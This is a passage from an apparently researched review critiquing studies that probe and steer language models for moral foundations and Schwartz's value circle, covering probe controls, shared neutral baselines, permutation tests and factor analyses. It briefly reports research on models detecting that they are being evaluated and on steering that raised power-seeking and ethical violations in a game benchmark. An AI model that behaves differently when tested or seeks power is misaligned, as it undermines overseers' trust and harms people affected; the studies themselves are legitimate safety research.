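Reblitz-Richardson studied three open models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 with about 1 billion and about 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations, including liberty. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes on 32 pairs per foundation and tested them on the other eight.

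In the smaller OLMo-2 model, every probe labelled all its test sentences correctly in at least one layer. Each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79%, even before allowing for the choice of the best layer. The main results are about the angles between the directions, which had an average cosine of about 0.26.

That number depends partly on the neutral texts. Suppose a and b are the average activity for two unrelated concepts and n is the average for neutral text, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. If both directions use the same neutral text, then

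(a − n) · (b − n) = n · n = 1.

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine between the directions is 1/2. Two unrelated concepts look related because both directions contain −n. If each concept has its own neutral texts, and the averages of those texts are also unrelated, the cosine is zero.

Reblitz-Richardson tested this with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (such as formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

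| Concepts | Neutral texts | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | Separate matches for each concept | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | Separate matches for each foundation | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One shared pool | 0.53 |

Yu and colleagues subtracted the same social-norm average from every foundation, so any similarity between their main directions would come partly from this subtraction. But the foundation directions also share something that the choice of neutral text did not create.

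The shared component may not be specifically moral. Tense and sentiment have little reason to resemble each other, while the six foundations all concern wrongdoing or its opposite, so six kinds of accident or six emotions would be a fairer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson says emotional charge is the main explanation left to rule out, and proposes testing emotional but non-moral sentences against matched neutral ones.

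Another of the paper's measures has a guaranteed result, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The six directions span five dimensions after centring, which is the maximum for six centred directions, and random directions reach it too. The result rules out a complete collapse into one direction but does not show how the foundations are organized.

### The test for individualizing and binding groups

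The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty are closer to one another than to the binding foundations. At layer 7 of the smaller OLMo-2 model, the average cosine is 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, so the groups are barely distinguishable.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference by comparing the theory's grouping with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten ways in total, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. In this model the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth, and the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80.

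The original five foundations would have the same problem, because there are also ten ways to divide them into groups of two and three. A researcher could get seven categories by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality while keeping liberty. There are 35 ways to divide seven categories into groups of three and four, so the minimum p-value would be 0.03. Until someone runs that test, the tiny difference between the averages is a better reason than the p-values to doubt that these sentences show a strong grouping.

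Care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, falling into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. Chance could also produce much of this pattern. Randomly splitting the foundations into two groups of three puts any given pair together 40% of the time, and care and sanctity were singled out from 15 possible pairs. Neighbouring layers also have similar activity, so the 16 layers are far from independent.

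Park and colleagues also found care close to purity, but they connected this to religious tweets about a hurricane. Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from the other foundations in most models. At layer 7 of OLMo-2, the cosine between care and sanctity is 0.23, below the average for all pairs. So the evidence for a special link between care and sanctity is weak.

Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the moral sentences without using their labels. The clusters barely matched the foundations. The best score at any layer was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. As with Park and colleagues' off-the-shelf embedding, the foundations are not the main way the model groups moral text. The model could still represent the foundations, since topic or sentence structure may vary more and so determine the clusters.

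A different experiment gives better evidence that the directions are specific to their foundations. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for a dilemma's own two foundations accounted for about 12% of the dilemma direction's squared length, compared with about 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. A general moral direction would not produce this difference, but shared vocabulary might, because Claude wrote both the dilemmas and the simpler sentences to fit the same categories.

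### Plural foundations or a single dimension of harm

Yu and colleagues argue that the separation between their foundation directions supports pluralist theories of human morality over accounts, such as Schein and Gray's, in which all moral judgement depends on perceived harm.

The argument has some force. If moral language varied only in how much harm it described, directions from care and sanctity vignettes would be nearly parallel, and the differences between foundations would disappear in the Reddit posts. The differences remained, except that the one between loyalty and authority largely disappeared. The models were not trained on the labels in this study, and people wrote the posts for their own purposes.

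But Schein and Gray do not claim that all immoral acts look alike, only that people condemn them all because they see harm in them. A model could represent many kinds of wrongdoing and still judge them all by harm. Suppose it uses four numbers per text:

| Text | Harm | Strangers | Nations | Shrines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man mocks a stranger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A spy sells state secrets | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
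| A tourist defiles a shrine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A diner wears pyjamas to a restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This model judges how wrong an act is only by the first number, harm. Subtracting the last row from each of the others gives three directions that span three dimensions, with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. Along each direction, the matching kind of wrongdoing scores highest. Steering along any of them raises the harm number and so makes the model's judgements harsher. Distinct directions and effective steering can therefore both appear in a model with a single moral dimension.

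Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for refusals in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. The 11 kinds of refusal they studied had different directions, but steering along any of these directions made a model refuse at broadly similar rates.

Separate directions are therefore almost as likely if Schein and Gray are right as if they are wrong. If the chances are, say, 90% and 95%, someone who started at 50% for pluralism should move only to 51%. Yu and colleagues list among their limitations that they do not know how the geometry relates to Schein and Gray's theory, and that statement is easier to defend than their conclusion.

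### A control with arbitrary kinds of harm

The missing control would use categories that nobody considers basic. A researcher could write vignettes about five kinds of harm, such as harm to people's bodies, savings, reputations, pets and gardens, then find directions and test them on labelled posts exactly as Yu and colleagues did. If harm to pets and harm to savings separated as well as care and sanctity do, the separation between foundations would be no reason to prefer five of them. If the kinds of harm largely overlapped while the foundations remained separate, the pluralist argument would be stronger.

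The closest existing study, *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), provides mixed evidence. It trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 kinds of harmful request, including employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. Each probe used ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones. Average test accuracy was 90%, so a probe can succeed on a category that isn't a basic moral kind.

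However, the 55 directions were nearly the same. At all but one layer, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. If the directions had equal lengths, the average cosine between them would be about 0.95, far above the 0.26 between Reblitz-Richardson's foundations. Foundations may differ more deeply than kinds of harm do. But Shah and colleagues compared every category with ordinary safe prompts instead of matched neutral sentences, which adds a shared component to every direction, and they probed a different part of the network. Settling the comparison would require a study that treats both sets of categories in the same way.

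Testing Schein and Gray's theory also requires measuring perceived harm. Researchers could ask people to rate how harmful and how wrong each vignette is, find the direction that tracks perceived harm in the care vignettes, and check whether it predicts how wrong people rate the sanctity vignettes. If it did, and adding the sanctity direction didn't improve the prediction, that would support the harm account. If the sanctity direction predicted wrongness ratings among vignettes rated equally harmful, that would support the pluralist account.

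### Control tasks and surface cues

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a general check on probes called a control task. Researchers train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapts this check to directions computed by subtracting averages. Noël studies evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activity shows that it is being tested. When Noël rebuilt a published set of directions with shuffled labels, they scored 70% to 116% of the published values, partly because the published method also picks the best layer.

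To build a control for the foundation directions, a researcher would mix the care and social-norm vignettes, split them randomly into two groups, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Scoring the resulting direction on the Reddit posts, with the same rule for choosing a layer, would show how much of a separation of 0.16 or 0.71 depends on the real labels. Directions built from arbitrary kinds of harm would probably also score higher than this control.

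Noël also found that a simple classifier could separate the two classes of the evaluation-awareness test set almost perfectly using only which words appear. The foundation vignettes also have surface cues. Yu and colleagues report that their loyalty vignettes average 14.7 words and their social-norm vignettes 11.9, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8. If the lengths are normally distributed, a randomly chosen loyalty vignette is longer than a social-norm one about 88% of the time. The loyalty direction may therefore contain a component for length, which would help on Reddit if moral posts are also longer. Sentiment differs too, with a standard tool rating the loyalty vignettes as mildly positive on average and the authority ones as mildly negative.

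### One foundation in several wordings

Noël's main finding is that the direction depends much more on the wording of the prompts than on the task. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and used all 36 combinations with the same tasks. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger models in one family appeared more or less aware of being tested.

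Noël did not study moral foundations, but the same problem could arise there. The original vignettes describe what "you see" someone do, and GPT-5-mini was told to imitate their phrasing. A care direction extracted from such sentences might differ greatly from one extracted from confessions, headlines or general rules. Tests on Reddit posts show that the direction partly carries over to another style, but they don't measure how much a different set of vignettes would change the angles between foundations.

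To check for such a method factor, a researcher could find directions for care and fairness in each of two styles of text. The two care directions should be closer to each other than either is to the fairness direction from the same style.

Reblitz-Richardson's replication suggests that this requirement is hard to meet. Reblitz-Richardson derived new directions for the larger OLMo-2 model from 30 of the original vignettes and compared them with the directions from Claude's sentences. The cosines between the two directions for the same foundation were 0.07 to 0.21. By comparison, directions for different foundations, all derived from Claude's sentences with the same method but at another layer, had an average cosine of 0.41. With only five vignettes per foundation, random error lowers the first set of cosines. Reblitz-Richardson treats the positive values as evidence that the directions belong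 to the model rather than to one set of sentences, but a general moral component would also make them positive. The comparison also needs the cosines between different foundations across the two sets, such as care in one and loyalty in the other.

### Vignettes written by language models

The theory also shapes the sentences that researchers use to find the directions. In their prompt for emotional harm, Yu and colleagues defined the category for GPT-5-mini and told it to leave out physical harm, authority roles and conflicts between groups. A scene in which a manager humiliates an employee would not qualify, because it involves authority as well as harm. Such rules make the labels clear but remove the overlaps between foundations that occur in real life.

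Human experts reviewed all the generated vignettes and checked their labels. In a separate survey, 39 participants rated how wrong the behaviour was in a sample of vignettes. The original vignettes averaged 3.45 out of 5 and the generated ones 3.31, which Yu and colleagues considered close enough to treat the two kinds as equivalent. The survey shows that the two kinds describe about equally serious wrongs, but not that ordinary readers would assign the generated vignettes to the intended foundations.

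The Reddit posts are the most valuable part of the study because no language model wrote them to fit a definition. But the study keeps only posts with one confident label, which makes the task easier. Scoring the remaining posts would show what happens when foundations overlap. For instance, a post that annotators labelled with both care and authority should score above the baseline on both directions.

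### The theory in the models' training text

Language models may also have learned moral foundations theory from web text, which contains its questionnaire, articles about the theory and collections of labelled examples. A model could learn from these that the five foundations are listed together, or which examples go with each.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how familiar 21 models are with four psychological questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models matched questions to the categories they measure with an average F1 of 0.94. This does not prove memorization, because someone who had never seen the questionnaire could assign "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" to authority from the wording alone.

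A harder task was to supply a missing key word from a question. Models succeeded 39% of the time on average, GPT-5 79% of the time, and GPT-5-mini, which wrote Yu and colleagues' additional vignettes, 54% of the time. These figures combine all four questionnaires, and Han and colleagues found weaker signs of memorization for the moral foundations than for personality traits or Schwartz's values. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, one of Yu and colleagues' 14 models, was poor at reproducing questions from only the questionnaire's name and a question number.

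The theory's presence in the training text weakens Yu and colleagues' suggestion that moral structure can emerge "from the statistical regularities of language alone", because some of that language may describe the structure directly. Its presence does not guarantee the geometry, however, since a sentence about a girl laughing in a school theatre may not activate anything the model has learned about Haidt and Graham.

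Researchers could use the OLMo models to test whether the directions come from the theory's own literature, because Ai2 publishes the models' training data. They could remove documents that mention the theory or contain its questionnaires, vignettes or labelled collections, retrain a small model, and find the directions again. As a control, they would retrain another copy after removing the same amount of unrelated text. If the directions and the angles between them stayed the same, that literature could not be their source.

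## Scoring steering directions against the value circle

Schwartz's circle predicts how every pair of values is related, so it allows a more detailed check of a model's geometry than the moral foundations do. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) ranked the pairs among 20 values by how similar their steering directions were. In the best case, this ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the one the circle predicts.

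### Twenty values and seven methods

The study uses 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. About 97% of the examples come from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers labelled with values, which Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*. Abootorabi and colleagues turned an argument's conclusion into the question and used its premise as the answer expressing the value. A language model wrote the other answer.

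They compared seven steering methods from two families. Four "distribution-driven" methods start from the model's internal activity as it processes the two kinds of answer. The simplest, CAA, subtracts the average activity for one kind from the average for the other. SAS does something similar with the features of a sparse autoencoder. SphericalSteer rotates the activity towards CAA's direction, and ODESteer moves it in small steps. The three "behavior-centric" methods (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) look for a change that makes the model favour the answer expressing the value, whatever direction that change takes.

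Each method gives 20 directions. After subtracting their average, the researchers computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs and compared it with

cos(18° × k),

where k is the number of steps between the two values by the shorter route round the circle. The predicted cosine is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training to follow instructions.

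| Source of the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Raw activity, without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Even for SAS, the circle explains only about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. Larger models in the same family usually matched the circle better. But Abootorabi and colleagues give two results for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 and 0.50, without explaining the difference. That gap is as large as many of the differences they report between models.

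### The theory as an answer key

Abootorabi and colleagues call the value circle a "robust ground truth" and grade the methods by how well their steering directions match it. They conclude that a method captures meaningful structure if its directions match, and suggest that it relies on shortcuts if they don't. They interpret the lower scores after instruction tuning as a drift in how the model represents values.

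This is a reasonable way to grade steering methods if one already accepts the theory, but the grades then cannot support the theory, because no result in the table would have counted against it. To use the correlations as evidence about the theory, a reader has to stop assuming it is true and consider all seven methods, including the three that showed almost no circle.

The answer key also goes beyond Schwartz's theory. Other researchers added the twentieth value, objectivity, and spacing the values equally, 18 degrees apart, is a further assumption.

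A method could score low without using shortcuts, because many different directions may lead a model to the same choice and a method trained on behaviour might find a different one each time. Its directions would then match no arrangement of values. To check this, a researcher could train the method twice on different examples of the same value and measure the cosine between the two resulting directions.

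The case for shortcuts also depends on both families steering equally well. They roughly did on Qwen, where OPT raised the rate at which the model chose the target value's answers by 9.6 percentage points and the distribution-driven methods raised it by 9.4 to 11.7. On Llama, however, CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer raised it by 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the behaviour-trained methods raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5.

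### Arguments with several labels

The 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 examples, so each argument appears under at least 2.7 values on average. Some of these values are neighbours on the circle. For example, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report an argument labelled with both benevolence (caring) and universalism (concern). Another, about economic sanctions, is labelled with societal security and universalism (concern), which are not neighbours.

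Double labels can bring unrelated values together, just as they can foundations. Suppose two values have directions of equal length at right angles, and an argument with both labels contributes the sum of the two. If a share p of each value's examples also has the other label, the cosine between the two averages is

2p / (1 + p²).

When a quarter of the examples are shared, the cosine is 0.47. If annotators often combine neighbouring values, that alone will make the directions show part of the circle.

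Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which about half the examples had only one label. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. They note that the correlation for raw activity fell too, and attribute this to the different mix of examples. But multiple labels could also have raised the original correlation for raw activity. About half the examples in the new sample still had several labels, so the remaining correlation may be partly due to them.

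The supposedly neutral answers are another weakness. Gemma 4 wrote most of them under instructions to object to the argument, for instance by questioning its cost or disputing its facts. Each direction therefore partly separates a human's argument from a machine's objection. Subtracting the average of the 20 directions removes whatever this contrast adds to all of them equally. The results also held when Gemma paraphrased every question and answer, so they do not depend on exact wording. An effect of topic is harder to rule out, because 79% of the arguments in the original collection concern just 71 controversial topics.

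### Shuffling the values

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51. The standard formula they used treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, but all the cosines come from 20 directions, so an error in one direction changes 19 of them.

The formula can greatly overstate significance for a smaller circle. Five values form ten pairs, and a correlation of 0.9 over ten independent pairs would have a p-value of about 0.0004. But five values have only 12 distinct circular orders, so even the best-fitting order would turn up by chance one time in 12.

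A permutation test takes this into account. The researcher leaves the cosines as they are, reassigns the 20 value names at random and recomputes the correlation. After 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is

(number of shuffles that match or beat the true order + 1) / 10,000.

Twenty values have about 6 × 10¹⁶ circular orders, so the number of orders is not a practical limit. A correlation of 0.51 would probably pass easily, though its p-value could not be close to 10⁻¹³. The correlation of 0.22 for raw activity is less certain to pass.

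Passing the test would show only that Schwartz's order beats a random one. Part of the match may again come from pairs of subtypes of the same broader value, which make up 11 of the 190 pairs. If those 11 pairs had the highest cosines and the rest were in random order, the correlation would still average about 0.14. Shuffling the 12 broader values as blocks would remove this advantage.

It would also help to compare the cosines with how often annotators assigned each pair of labels together, a control that Yeste and Rosso used alongside their random circle. If these frequencies predicted the cosines as well as the circle does, there would be little reason to credit the theory.

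Abootorabi and colleagues ran a smaller test with the six foundations of the revised moral foundations theory. With CAA, the average cosine was about 0.10 higher within the individualizing and binding groups than between them, on both Qwen and Llama. This supports the grouping more than Reblitz-Richardson's results did. But six foundations can be split into a pair and a group of four in only 15 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.07, which is again too high for significance.

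### Steering one value and measuring another

If steering a model towards achievement also makes it favour power, the relation between the two values affects what the model does. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by steering towards each value in turn and measuring how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. They averaged the effects at each distance round the circle, from one step to ten.

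The effects of the distribution-driven methods tended to shrink with distance, as the theory predicts. The rank correlation between closeness and average effect ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the behaviour-trained methods, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and was negative on Llama.

The transfer result is better evidence than the angles, because directions could form a perfect circle without affecting any of the model's choices. But the two results are not independent. If the directions for achievement and power have a cosine of 0.5, adding one also moves the model half as far along the other. The transfer result therefore mainly shows that the angles matter for behaviour, and adds less as separate confirmation of the circle.

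Abootorabi and colleagues also say that steering towards a value suppresses opposing ones, but they measured effects relative to the average change. Suppose steering towards power raises achievement by 12 percentage points and benevolence by 4, and the average rise is 8. After subtracting the average, benevolence scores −4, even though steering made the model choose benevolent answers more often. The raw changes would show whether opposing values fell.

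There are only about 20 test questions per value, so a single changed answer moves a result by about five percentage points. The questions also come from the same labelled arguments as the examples used to find the directions. A test question for one value can also express a second value, and steering towards the second would then help for reasons unrelated to whether the two values have compatible motives.

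Across 14 combinations of method and model, a method's match with the circle had a correlation of 0.84 with one measure of transfer, and its success on the target value had a correlation of 0.78. With so few observations, the difference between the two predictors is negligible.

### Ten axes in a plane

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, derived value directions from text that models had written themselves. They had each model answer 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an answer expressed a given value. They then subtracted averages, as in CAA, to get a direction for each value.

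They did this twice for each of Schwartz's original ten values, once with no special instructions and once with a prompt to prioritize that value. They then used each value's two directions to derive a shared axis, which captures what the two have in common, and a difference axis at right angles to it.

They then used principal component analysis to find the strongest dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two components explained 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared axes. The figure would be 22% for ten unrelated axes at right angles to one another, so the shared axes lie fairly close to a plane. The percentage does not show whether the axes form a circle in that plane, or what order they follow.

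To measure that, Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled the ten points to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. Guilford's project used the same Procrustes method, but in a plane there is only one rotation angle to adjust, so it is harder to force a match. The fit score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled value labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
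| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |

In two of the three models, the shared axes barely beat random directions. They beat shuffled labels by more, and Han and colleagues conclude that the order of the values fits the theory significantly better than chance. But their 95% interval for shuffled labels in the first model, 0.160 to 0.181, is so narrow that it must describe the average over many shuffles, whereas a permutation test measures how often a single shuffle fits as well as the true order.

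A rough calculation gives an idea of the answer. For ten points scattered at random in a plane, the average fit to an evenly spaced circle is 1/6, or 0.167, almost exactly the figure for shuffled labels. The chance that one such scatter reaches a fit of x, for x below 0.5, is

2(1 − x)⁸ − (1 − 2x)⁸.

This is about 12% for the larger Qwen model, 19% for Llama and 21% for the smaller Qwen model. None of the three would meet the usual 5% threshold by itself. A computer could try all 181,440 circular orders of the ten values and replace these estimates with exact figures.

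Han and colleagues found a closer fit, 0.60 to 0.71, when they combined the values into Schwartz's four broad groups. But four groups have only three possible circular orders, so the right one comes up by chance a third of the time.

The difference axes showed no circle, so the plotting method does not produce a circle from every set of ten axes. But there was little reason to expect these axes to follow the circle, because they describe the contrast between two ways of getting a model to express a value.

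Some similarity may also come from the wording of the prompts, which included definitions of the values. For example, universalism and benevolence are neighbours on the circle, and their definitions both mention welfare.

The same study also measured behaviour in a test that does not depend on value labels. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. This fits the value circle, which places power and benevolence in opposition, though most people would have predicted it without the theory.

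### How circles can arise by themselves

Principal component analysis can turn a straight line into a curve. Suppose values actually varied along a single line, from left-wing to right-wing, and each was similar only to its nearest neighbours. Apart from stretching, the first two components would place them near the points

x = cos t, y = cos 2t,

where t runs from 0 at one end of the line to π at the other. Because cos 2t = 2 cos² t − 1, the second coordinate depends entirely on the first. The points form a horseshoe, even though the values differ in only one respect. A horseshoe can look like a circle with a gap, so the most informative pairs are those on either side of the gap. On a true circle they should be as similar as any other neighbours.

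Research on people has a similar problem. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, used unfolding, a method that puts people and values on one map so that each person is close to the values they rate as important. The researcher gets the distances by subtracting each rating from a constant. If the highest rating and the constant are both 6, the distances range from 0 to 5. If the constant is 1,000, all the distances are almost equal, and the values form a ring around a tight cluster of people. Borg and Bardi point out that any ratings produce this ring when the constant is that large, and that the map then seems to fit perfectly.

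### The circle within people and across them

Much of the evidence for the human value circle comes from correlations across people. People who put more weight on achievement also tend to put more weight on power. But Schwartz's explanation is about motives that conflict within one person, and a pattern across people can differ from the pattern within each of them. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

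Borg and Bardi analysed six samples, from 69 British students to 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive, so people who rated one value highly tended to rate most others highly too. Researchers usually remove this tendency by subtracting each person's average rating. Maps of the correlations supported the circle with or without this step, but the step made them rounder. In the European sample, it reduced the misfit to a perfect circle from 0.101 to 0.045.

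Subtracting the average also creates some of the apparent conflict between values, just as it can make foundations look opposed. If all ten values have equal variance after the subtraction, the correlations between them must average −1/9. The same effect occurs with the 20 steering directions, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the directions' average too.

Unfolding comes closer to testing the claim about individuals because it uses each person's ratings directly. According to Borg and Bardi, earlier work on five of the samples found circles in two dimensions after subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings. The unadjusted ratings from the 69 students did not form a circle in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the values formed an almost flat ring in nearly the predicted order. A person's distance from the ring mostly reflected their average rating.

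This supports the circle as a description of people's priorities. But the analysis uses one map for everyone, so the circle could appear even if some people's ratings do not follow it. Gollan and Witte (2014) instead examined whether the circle applies to each person's own profile of ratings. The strength of the pattern also varies by country. In European Social Survey data, an axis that sets growth against self-protection explained 22% of the variation in answers in one Austrian sample, but less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey and Ukraine. The circle is therefore a less reliable standard for scoring steering directions than Abootorabi and colleagues assume.

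Ratings collected once also cannot show what happens to a person's other values when they pursue one of them. Unlike a questionnaire, steering lets a researcher strengthen one value in a model and see what happens to the rest. To test for conflict directly, a researcher could steer a model towards achievement, give it dilemmas that set personal success against helping a friend, and check whether it becomes less likely to recommend helping.

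## Questionnaires, sorting tasks and value lists drawn from model output

Researchers who look for directions inside a model compute one for each category in the theory, so the number of categories is fixed in advance. Other designs don't set the number beforehand, so a factor analysis of models' answers might find two factors or nine, and clustering value words from conversations might produce groups that no psychologist has proposed. Researchers and models still shape the result by writing the statements, choosing whose answers to compare and naming the groups.

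### What takes the place of people

Factors describe how answers vary across people, so a researcher who gives a questionnaire to language models must decide what to treat as a person. That choice determines where the variation comes from. Answers from different models differ largely because of how companies trained them. Answers from different personas that one model imitates, such as a nurse or a retired soldier, differ because of the prompts and what the model has learned about such people. Repeated answers from one model to the same prompt differ only because the model samples words randomly.

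Correlations between answers also depend on how the questions are asked. If a researcher asks one model each question in a separate conversation and repeats this 50 times, nothing links a particular answer about care to a particular answer about loyalty, so the covariance between the two questions is zero apart from chance, whatever the model's values are. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) instead treats each conversation as one person and examines correlations between answers within it. This allows a structure to appear in the answers, but the model can draw on its earlier answers, so some correlations may arise because it keeps later answers consistent with them.

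### Why average scores say nothing about structure

Many studies report only a model's average score on each foundation. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3 and PaLM each question of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 50 times, took the most common answer to each, and added these up by foundation. It compared the totals with those of liberals and conservatives and found that most of the models came closest to conservatives. The scoring key produces five scores whatever structure the answers have, as it does with human respondents.

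Suppose four personas score 1, 2, 4 and 5 on care. If their fairness scores are also 1, 2, 4 and 5, the two foundations correlate perfectly. If their fairness scores are 5, 4, 2 and 1, the correlation is −1. Care and fairness each average 3 in both cases.

A model's average scores can look human even when its answers don't depend on the questions. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared six open models with 1,282 Norwegians. Scores on each foundation could range from 6 to 36. A model that answered 3.5 to everything would score 21 on every foundation, close to the Norwegian averages for loyalty (21.6), authority (22.0) and purity (20.0). Three of the models failed a check on the two attention questions. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, passed 99% of the time with the usual scale but only 30% of the time with the numbering reversed,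 which suggests that it was responding to the digits rather than their meaning.

The Norwegians' answers show the theory's two groups clearly. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations across the groups range from 0.08 to 0.37. Andersen and Dichas say their design cannot test for this pattern in the models because they asked each question in a new conversation. When they tried to simulate many respondents from a model's answer probabilities, the covariances between questions shrank towards zero.

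Personas could supply the missing variation, but researchers often remove it by averaging results across personas. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far moral foundation scores move when a model plays different characters. One persona raised authority and purity, which the theory groups together, but another raised loyalty and fairness, which belong to different groups. These personas were chosen to illustrate large shifts, so they are weak evidence of the usual pattern.

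*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) averages each persona's answers to the revised questionnaire into six foundation scores. It compares these with scores derived from the persona's cultural traits, which a model rated using definitions of the same six foundations. Both sets of scores assume the theory's categories, so agreement between them cannot test those categories. A factor analysis of the answers to individual questions, with personas as respondents, could test them.

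Matching human averages does not guarantee matching the relations between variables either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, cites earlier work in which artificial samples had the right averages but the wrong marginal effects (how much answers change with another variable).

### Factor analyses of model answers

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated repeated samples from a model as separate respondents. They collected 401 sets of answers from each of three GPT models and compared them with answers from 365 British adults. The two questionnaires measured personality, not moral values. One covers six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other covers "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

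A version of GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some questions every time, which ruled out factor analysis of its answers. The other two models' answers about dark traits shared too little variation for factors to exist. On the six broad traits, the expected factor model fitted the British adults' answers rather badly, with a CFI of 0.75. It produced correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and did not converge for GPT-4.

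Exploratory analysis found factors in both models, but they made little sense. The first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded questions, whose answers researchers flip before the analysis. A tendency to agree would produce this kind of factor, because samples that agree with more statements would score lower on all the flipped ones.

A researcher who looked only at the average scores could have taken them as evidence that the questionnaires worked. Among the British adults, people who scored higher on honesty-humility scored lower on the dark traits, with correlations of −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, at −0.22 to −0.24.

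These results are a reason for caution about human questionnaires, but they are weak evidence about human traits. Asking one person the same questions 401 times would not reveal the traits on which people differ, and a model may be more like one person than a population, as Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoided that problem by treating 50 different models as individual respondents. They gave the models 45 questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a survey of Schwartz's values, and used parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep for each questionnaire.

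| Questionnaire | Models with complete answers | Questions | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| Schwartz's values | 35 | 30 | 3 |
| "Gavagai" | 45 | 8 | 2 |

The two factors for moral foundations could be the individualizing and binding groups, but they could equally be the two question types, as in Pakistan. The number of factors does not show which questions belong together. The models' answers to the Gavagai scale, which asks about a made-up word, also yielded two factors (third row), which is another reason for caution. The factors for the two real questionnaires are also unstable because there were barely more models than questions.

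Plisiecki and colleagues then reduced each of the 45 questionnaires to one score per model and looked for dimensions that all the questionnaires shared. The strongest accounted for 47.1% of the variance, compared with about 8% expected by chance if the scores were unrelated. It ran from models more willing to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations to models more willing to endorse socially desirable statements. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, disagreement among the models shrank more on some questions than on others. A score built from the questions where it shrank correlated at 0.86 with the shared dimension.

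Two models can differ on a moral questionnaire partly because companies trained them to talk about themselves differently. Even if answers across models fit five factors perfectly, those factors might reflect five training habits.

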